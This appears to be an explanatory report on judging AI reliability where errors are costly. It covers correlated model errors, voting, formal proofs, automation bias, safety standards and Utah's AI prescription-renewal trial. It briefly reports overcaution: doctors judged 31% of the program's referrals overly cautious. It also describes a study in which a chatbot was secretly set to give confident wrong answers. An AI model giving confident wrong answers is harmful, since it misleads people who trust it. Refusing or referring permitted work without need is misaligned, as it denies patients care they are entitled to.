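More than half of the first 100 reviews turn up an error. Between the 200th and 500th reviews, the person has to check 20 answers for each error. The last five errors are the hardest to find because the model was as confident about them as about its best answers.

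None of this works without discrimination between right and wrong answers. If the model's AUROC were 0.5, the 100 answers sent to a person would contain about ten errors, and about 90 of the other 900 would be wrong, so their error rate would still be 10%. The review would catch no more errors than checking 100 answers at random.

Calibration matters when a system uses a fixed threshold to make decisions. A hospital with time to review 100 orders a day can pick the 100 with the lowest confidence, even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated. But if it wants to review every order with more than a 1% chance of being wrong, orders given a 1% chance of error must be wrong about 1% of the time. Autocorrect also needs calibrated probabilities when it compares them with a threshold.

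*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list, and guarantees that the list contains the right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The software first takes a set of past cases with known answers and scores how badly each right answer fits the model's prediction. With 99 past cases and a 90% guarantee, it uses the 90th lowest score as its cut-off. For each new question, it lists every possible answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

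The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce long lists.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. A new kind of patient, or a software update that changes the scores, can violate this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a hospital's lists could meet it and still, like System A, be wrong for every child. The 90% does not apply separately to lists with a single answer, which a busy user would be most tempted to accept without checking.

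### Asking other models

If three models each get 90% of answers right and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

A majority vote would reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. With five models, it would be less than 1%.

Now suppose that 7% of questions mislead all three models in the same way, and that their other errors are independent. Each model is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only 92.7% of the time. Adding more models of this kind cannot bring the majority's error rate below 7%.

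Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

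Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, the models individually matched the reference labels 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have matched about 98% of the time. The models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been.

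On another 300 pairs, the vote scored 68%, slightly below the average model's 71%. That gap is small enough to be chance, but if the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 80%.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the correlation between the stronger models, which hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each of the 400 pairs. Wrong reference labels, which can make correct answers count as shared errors, probably explain some of the correlation but not most of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had small models make rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its questions for possibly wrong reference answers. Removing those questions changed the models' shared errors by only about 5%.

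The usual way to express the loss is to ask how many independent models would provide as much information. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the estimation study, the correlation ρ was 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones, and even a million would be worth less than 1.7. On Hossain's 400 pairs, the three leading models' answers were worth 1.41 independent ones. This number measures information and does not predict a vote's accuracy. Adding weaker models raised it to 3.83, but the larger group's vote was right only 91.5% of the time because the weaker models made more mistakes of their own.

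A vote can also be worse than using the best model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and would be a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model was best, so the paper's conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Some of the shared errors were also caused by the test, since a few questions referred to documents the models had not seen.

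Asking the same model again can be even less useful. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions and computer code. Taking a majority of three answers from the same model hardly reduced errors at all. Different models did better, but their underlying judgments still had a correlation of about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

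Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 90% and ρ = 0.6, the result is 4.9%. An infinite committee of such models would make more mistakes than three independent ones.

Repeated voting can also make a wrong answer more stable. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested whether models could find faults in mathematical solutions. It reports that one score for GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, fell from 76.3% to 32.0% when the model's repeated answers were put to a vote. If that score is simply the share of correct answers, voting alone could not have lowered it below about 53%, so something else in the setup probably differed. Still, when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting can only reinforce it.

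Checkers that work in different ways may be less likely to make the same errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a program that examines each step of a solution with two AI judges that assess the solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on fifteen problems, but all three did so on only two. A majority vote was more precise and covered more problems than any single checker. Fifteen problems is a small sample, but the result fits the theory that a vote helps most when the checkers have different weaknesses.

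Disagreement between models can also serve as an alarm, as it did when the hospital ran its dosing system twice. The number of votes required determines how sensitive the alarm is. Li and Hai set this number according to the severity of each kind of mistake, which reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for errors the models share brought the reduction to 16%. Because a wrong dose can be so harmful, a hospital might accept a dose only if every model agrees.

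### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) how well voting can work when errors are mostly independent. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, models that tried to write out a whole solution began to fail at around six disks.

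Meyerson and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for one move at a time. Each request contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy to follow. The model had to give the next move and the resulting positions. The software repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new positions to the next request. It threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.

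If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have essentially no chance of completing a million moves correctly if it tried each move only once. Requiring a three-vote lead before accepting a move lowers the error rate to about one in a billion per move and gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. A four-vote lead would be enough for a billion moves. There were no errors in the actual run.

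This seems to contradict Li and Hai's finding that asking one model repeatedly is nearly pointless, but the two studies involved different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini could apply the strategy and only occasionally slipped. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. Li and Hai's models had to judge whether a claim or a program was correct, and they tended to misjudge the same cases each time. Some moves in the puzzle were still difficult, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. A single move on which the model gave a wrong answer more often than the right one could have ruined the solution.

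Few tasks can be divided this way. Someone has to know the steps in advance, each step has to need only a little information, and the right answer has to be more likely than any particular wrong one. The votes also have to be easy to compare, as they are when all correct votes name the same move. Two good paragraphs of a legal brief are almost never identical. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and acknowledge that finding one is a separate problem. They have promising early results with software that finds the steps itself, but on multiplying large numbers, which is still a task with exact answers.

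A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but say they were testing whether models can carry out long processes. If a task can be divided into a million exactly specified steps, ordinary software should perhaps do as many of them as possible.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A *machine-checked proof* is an argument written in a formal language so that a program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. The author's blind spots don't matter, because the checker does not rely on the author's judgment.

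In October 2026, Anthropic announced a project of this kind with Theorem, a software verification company. Anthropic's Claude wrote exact mathematical statements based on existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see if it crashes. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source software libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

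The work exposed bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random tests are very unlikely to trigger such a bug, however long they run. A proof covers every input within its conditions, so it avoids the limit set by the rule of three for the properties it covers. Claude also repaired bugs and proved the corrected versions correct.

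These proofs establish specific properties of specific programs, which do one thing at a time on one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A dosing program proven never to crash could still recommend ten times the right dose, unless someone had also specified the right dose and the proof covered it. The proofs also don't measure how reliable Claude is, because an unreliable author with a good checker and enough tries can produce the same proofs.

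People still have to check the statement that was proved, which can be far shorter than the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the theorem fits on one line. A statement of what a software library should do is longer and easier to get wrong, and nobody knows how to write one that defines a good summary of an appointment.

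There can also be gaps between the proof and the running program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a compression program with a machine-checked proof. The test found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the software on which the program ran. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, though this is no evidence that the reply is correct. FlashProve's developers do not promise that their paper, the formal version and the running code all match, so someone has to read the formal statements by hand.

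### Why people accept wrong answers

Most work has no exact specification, so a person usually makes the last check. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called *automation bias*. They can follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) measured how often people follow a chatbot that is wrong. In the first experiment, at the University of Pennsylvania, 359 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A random third worked alone, while the others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong one to the rest, with a confident explanation either way.

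| | Share of questions people got right |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions, and they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence in their own answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

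Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt the machine's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They repeated the test in two more experiments, bringing the total to 1,372 people. The effect persisted when one experiment added time pressure and when the other paid people for right answers and gave them feedback after each question. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

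People with access to the chatbot scored about 51% on average across its right and wrong answers, better than people without it, so relying on it was reasonable overall. If they had followed it in the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have raised their average score as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. But a strategy that raises the average score can still be a poor way to check the chatbot's answers.

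The study also differs from professional review. People working alone got more than half of the answers wrong, which means many participants lacked the knowledge to catch the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that people find tempting, so both were prone to the same errors, much as two models are. A pharmacist who checks a drug dose, by contrast, knows the subject and has a duty to look. The experiments show that having a person present doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the answer, but they can't be used to estimate how many wrong doses a hospital's pharmacists would miss.

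Errors are harder to catch when an answer is well written. Manrique and colleagues scored free-text answers to their Colombian law questions for how directly they addressed the question and how correct they were. Models that addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct, so a reader who judged answers by how relevant they sounded would often have trusted the wrong model. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct.

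### The problem with rare errors

People are worse at catching rare errors. Psychologists have found this *prevalence effect* in people who search images for rare targets. Boredom is not the only cause, because signs of error are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose 60% of wrong drug orders look odd to a pharmacist, and so do 3% of correct ones. If one order in ten is wrong, an odd-looking order has a 69% chance of being wrong, and the pharmacist will soon learn to investigate. If one order in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is only 2%. The pharmacist would have to investigate about 50 odd-looking orders to find one error, and will be tempted to stop.

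Better AI can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors, though not by enough to cancel out the improvement. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong, but only 30% when 0.1% are wrong. The share of outputs still wrong after review falls from 2% to 0.07%. But the low error rate in the second case comes almost entirely from the AI, and a hospital that believes its reviewers still catch 80% of errors will have 3.5 times as many remaining errors as it expects.

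Automated checks make the remaining errors harder for a reviewer to catch. Those errors are rarer, and they are the ones where the model was confident and other models agreed. They may well seem right to the reviewer too.

Reviews should work better when people get fewer cases and more of those cases contain errors. A pharmacist with 100 minutes can spend six seconds on each of 1,000 answers or a minute on each of the 100 least confident. In the earlier example, 60 of those 100 were wrong, so the pharmacist would also stay in practice at spotting errors. The pharmacist still needs to check a small random sample of the confident answers, because otherwise nobody would notice if the model began to make mistakes there.

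Another way to catch errors is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the machine's. Its answer then can't influence theirs, and any disagreement is a reason to look again. This takes about as much work as doing the job without AI, so it suits a few high-stakes decisions better than a day's worth of routine notes.

Reviewers also need something to compare the output with. They can judge whether a doctor's note is plausible by rereading it, but they need to play back the relevant part of the recording to check it against what the patient said. Software can make this easier, for example by linking each sentence in the note to the moment in the recording that supports it.

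Finally, an organization can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, rather than assume that they are checking. Suppose it hides 50 known mistakes among a month's outputs, and the reviewers find 30 of them, or 60%. If they also found 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so about eight got through. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any planted errors the reviewers miss. But the practice also gives reviewers regular examples of what to look for.

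## What criteria decide whether a system may be used where errors are costly?

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system for high-stakes work can apply four tests. They can ask whether the system costs less than the alternative once errors are counted, whether it performs at least as well as a competent person, whether it keeps dangerous failures below a fixed limit, or whether there is a documented case that it is safe. A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Aviation and industrial engineers use numerical limits that get stricter as the possible harm gets worse, but neither EU nor US law sets a general limit of this kind for AI.

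### Four tests of one prescription program

Suppose a health service receives 100,000 requests a year to renew prescriptions. Doctors handle them now, and a company offers an AI program that would handle them without a doctor. A renewal is dangerous if it puts the patient at risk of serious harm, for example because the patient's kidneys have become too weak for the drug. Slow renewals also do harm, because some patients run out of medicine while they wait. The table gives invented figures for one year.

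| | Doctors | AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous renewals | 30 | 40 |
| Patients who run out of medicine | 2,000 | 200 |
| Cost of handling the requests | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The *expected-cost test* adds up all the harm and expense. If a dangerous renewal costs $20,000 on average and running out of medicine costs $300, the doctors' total is $1.7 million and the program's is $910,000, so the program passes. It would still pass if a dangerous renewal cost up to $99,000.

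The *human-equality test* requires the program to do at least as well as a competent person. The program fails this test because it made 40 dangerous renewals, compared with the doctors' 30.

Under a *fixed ceiling*, the health service decides in advance how many dangerous renewals it will tolerate. The program passes if the limit is one in 2,000, or 50 a year. If the limit is one in 10,000, both the program and the doctors fail. A strict ceiling applied only to AI can therefore exclude a program while leaving in place a human service that also exceeds the limit.

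A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the company tested its program only on patients under 65, although half of the health service's requests come from older people, and has no plan to retest it after updates. The safety case fails even if the program's average results are good.

| Test | Result | What would reverse it |
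|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Pass | A dangerous renewal costs more than $99,000 |
| Human equality | Fail | The comparison is with overworked doctors who make 60 dangerous renewals |
| Fixed ceiling | Pass | The limit is one in 10,000 |
| Safety case | Fail | The company tests older patients and plans for updates |

Expected cost is a sensible test for autocorrect, where the same person gets the benefit of good corrections and the harm of bad ones. It is less convincing here, because the health service saves $450,000 on handling while ten more patients face danger. A ceiling protects those patients better, but it doesn't count the benefit to the 1,800 others who would no longer run out of medicine.

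The safety case is the most demanding of the four and can include the others, since its central claim might be that the program stays below a ceiling or outperforms doctors. Its weakness is that the people who write it usually want the system to be approved. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case is much more trustworthy if someone independent has tried to prove it wrong.

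### Is it enough to match a person?

The best reason to accept a program that is as good as a person is that rejecting it doesn't make anyone safer. Patients, for example, would still need their prescriptions renewed, and the people who renew them now also make mistakes.

Critics of Doctronic's prescription-renewal program in Utah wanted the state to require that the program see each patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replies that many ordinary renewals happen without one. Pharmacists in most US states can give an emergency refill of a long-term medicine based only on their dispensing records. In clinics, a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Requiring the full record would hold the program to a standard that several existing ways of renewing prescriptions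 don't meet.

The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford the drug.

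The main argument against the human-equality test is that a program's failures can share a cause, as they did when a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars at once. If 100 doctors make 30 dangerous renewals between them, the mistakes probably have many causes, but a program's 30 might all come from one drug interaction it always misses. That number could rise quickly if one of the drugs became more popular.

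People also have information that a program lacks. The memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and that an emergency doctor can examine them. It adds that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the program is for. This weakens the comparison with pharmacists and emergency doctors.

Testers often judge whether a program performs as well as doctors by how often doctors agree with it. In a letter about the Utah trial, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that a program is safe to use independently. If the program never asks about a symptom, a doctor who reads its summary may also wrongly approve the prescription renewal, and the test will count this as agreement.

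Matching a person's performance is a reasonable minimum, provided the comparison counts dangerous errors separately and covers each main group of patients. It isn't enough on its own for a program that will make the same decision thousands of times.

### Limits that depend on severity

Aviation regulators set fixed limits on how often failures may occur, with stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the best known of these, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The table gives the usual limits for large airliners.

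| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Discomfort or minor injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them:

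(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

The chemical industry and many others use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. At each level, the type of limit depends on how often the system has to act. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or runs continuously, it limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

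| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by working out how much protection they need. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without a shutdown valve, and the plant can tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years, the valve may fail only once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 3.

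The invented prescription program has the same limit as the valve, one dangerous failure in 2,000, but it does not qualify as a SIL 3 system because it handles a request about every five minutes, while the valve acts once in ten years. At that limit, the program would make 50 dangerous renewals a year, or one every 175 hours, and even SIL 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. This comparison is harsh because the renewals are spread across many patients, and someone with four renewals a year would face a yearly risk of about one in 500. A failure rate therefore means little without knowing how often the system acts and how many people it affects.

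### Why learned models are a poor fit

These numerical limits work best for parts that wear out, such as valves and sensors, because engineers can measure how often they break. Software, by contrast, fails when an input triggers a mistake already in the code, and testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. Aviation and industrial standards therefore require a stricter development process where failure would be worse, rather than proof of a software failure rate. This process includes written requirements, independent reviews, and tests that exercise every part of the code.

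Learned models don't suit that process either. A programmer can point to the line of code that carries out a requirement, but no single number among a model's billions corresponds to "do not renew this drug for a patient with failing kidneys". Testing every line of code also reveals little, because a model runs much the same arithmetic for every input. And no one can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use learned models to recognize pedestrians.

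A model can also do harm when nothing is broken. The main car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. The car industry wrote another standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise even when a system works as designed, such as a camera system mistaking a white truck for the sky. Engineers look for conditions that could mislead the system, test the system under them, and restrict where the car may drive if they can't reduce the risk enough.

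ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, the testing of the model and monitoring after sale, and requires developers to combine the evidence in an argument that the AI is safe enough. UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles, also requires a safety case and leaves the developer to justify the numbers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a similar approach, called *learning assurance*. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and checks how well the model handles data it hasn't seen. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists crews or works with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's plan, also from 2024, distinguishes models that stay fixed after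 training from those that keep learning in service, and begins with lower-risk uses.

These proposals replace proof that the code is correct with evidence about data, conditions and monitoring. This is sensible, but a developer still has to judge whether the data include every situation that matters, and nobody has found a way to show that they do to the standard aviation expects for catastrophic failures. For now, the safest design uses the learned model only where another system or a person can prevent a catastrophe if the model fails.

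### What EU and US law require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to dispatch ambulances. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, they must reduce the risk that it learns from its own biased outputs.

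The article sets no minimum accuracy. A single figure would make little sense for both job applications and ambulances, but the word "appropriate" gives developers very little guidance until technical standards fill in the details.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch.

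Most of these duties were to take effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, such as weapons.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI programs as devices. Normally, a company needs a new review when it makes a significant change to a device, which is awkward for software that may improve every few months. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new review. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

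Under such a plan, the company must set the standard for a new version before it knows how well that version performs, so it can't lower the standard afterwards.

The FDA sets no general accuracy figure, but individual approvals can depend on specific targets. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. The trial's targets were to detect more than 85% of cases and to clear more than 82.5% of people without the disease. The program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Numbers like these are possible because the task is narrow and specialists can establish the right answer.

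### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic's program began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The program confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, and looks up the prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

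Utah law doesn't normally allow this, so the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months. Patients who are harmed can still sue. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

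The contract requires the company to report measures such as how often doctors agree with the program, but it sets no required scores. One measure is the share of requests the program approves, which is a strange benchmark for safety because the program could raise that share by approving requests from patients it should have referred to a doctor.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April, it called for the trial's immediate suspension. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient before every refill, and that patients who aren't reassessed can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

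The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that Doctronic had to show consistent safety before each new phase, and that officials could change or cancel the trial at any time. This was a good answer to the call for immediate suspension, but it didn't address the board's deeper objection to the later phases, when no doctor would look at most renewals before the patient received the drug.

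Officials did tighten the terms. The May memorandum proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The office also told Doctronic to remove a clause from its terms of service saying the company could not be held liable for malpractice. As a compromise on medical records, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and write down the reasons of those who declined.

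Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it raises the figure to 97%.

The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had doubts, and so could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since arranged an independent evaluation.

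The program referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Too much caution is the safer error. But Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the first-phase results will no longer describe the program in use.

About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate risks at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, so it was too early to apply an expected-cost test to the trial.

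Utah set numerical criteria for some later trials, including Legion's program, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's, which prescribes creams and gels for acne. The figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce and *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

| Program | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
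|---|---|
| Doctronic, about 190 common drugs | No figure in the contract |
| Legion, psychiatric drugs | Over 98% for the first 250 requests, over 99% for the next 1,000 |
| Nolla Health, acne treatments | At least 95%, with no patient missed who should have gone straight to a doctor |

Doctronic's 91% would fall below all of these thresholds, and its 97% would meet only Nolla's. A lower threshold for acne creams makes sense, because mistakes with them usually do less harm. Nolla's rule about missed patients is better still, because it treats one kind of error as worse than the rest.

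But high agreement may be the wrong requirement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree about nine times in ten, even a perfect program could not reach 98% agreement. A program could reach it more easily by imitating the doctors' habits, including the bad ones.

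The samples are also small. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400, by the rule of three. For Nolla, a physician reviews prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). If ten of those patients should have gone straight to a doctor and the program caught all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such patients in the long run.

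Utah was right to let the first phase continue, because doctors were checking every renewal and the trial was producing evidence that nobody else had. That evidence doesn't yet justify letting the program act alone on drugs such as blood thinners. In August, after seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US defense department, now called the Department of War, disagreed publicly over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. He opposed the surveillance mainly because it threatens people's liberties, and the weapons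 mainly on grounds of reliability.

Amodei accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but wrote that today's most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the weapons would also need oversight and safeguards that don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but by his account the department had not accepted.

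The department wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. On this view, the law and the chain of command should determine what the military does with a product, as they do with aircraft or ammunition. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies, but argued that a supplier can decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

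The department then excluded Anthropic from military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Whether the government may exclude a supplier is a separate question from whether the supplier's models are reliable enough for weapons.

Neither side publicly proposed an acceptable failure rate. Amodei's statement contains no test results and doesn't specify how reliable a model would have to be. His conclusion is plausible, since leading models still miscount objects in pictures and give different answers on different runs. But picture puzzles are a poor substitute for testing a weapon. The department would be better placed to run such tests because it knows the targets and conditions.

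Pentagon policy requires something like a safety case for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development and again before use. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack. Like the EU's requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, it leaves whoever applies the rule to decide what is appropriate.

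The human-equality test is especially hard to apply to weapons that identify targets. Soldiers also misidentify targets, so a weapon that did so less often might save lives. But a fault in one model could affect every weapon that runs it at once, and nobody can undo an attack. Those are good reasons to require such weapons to perform much better than an average soldier.

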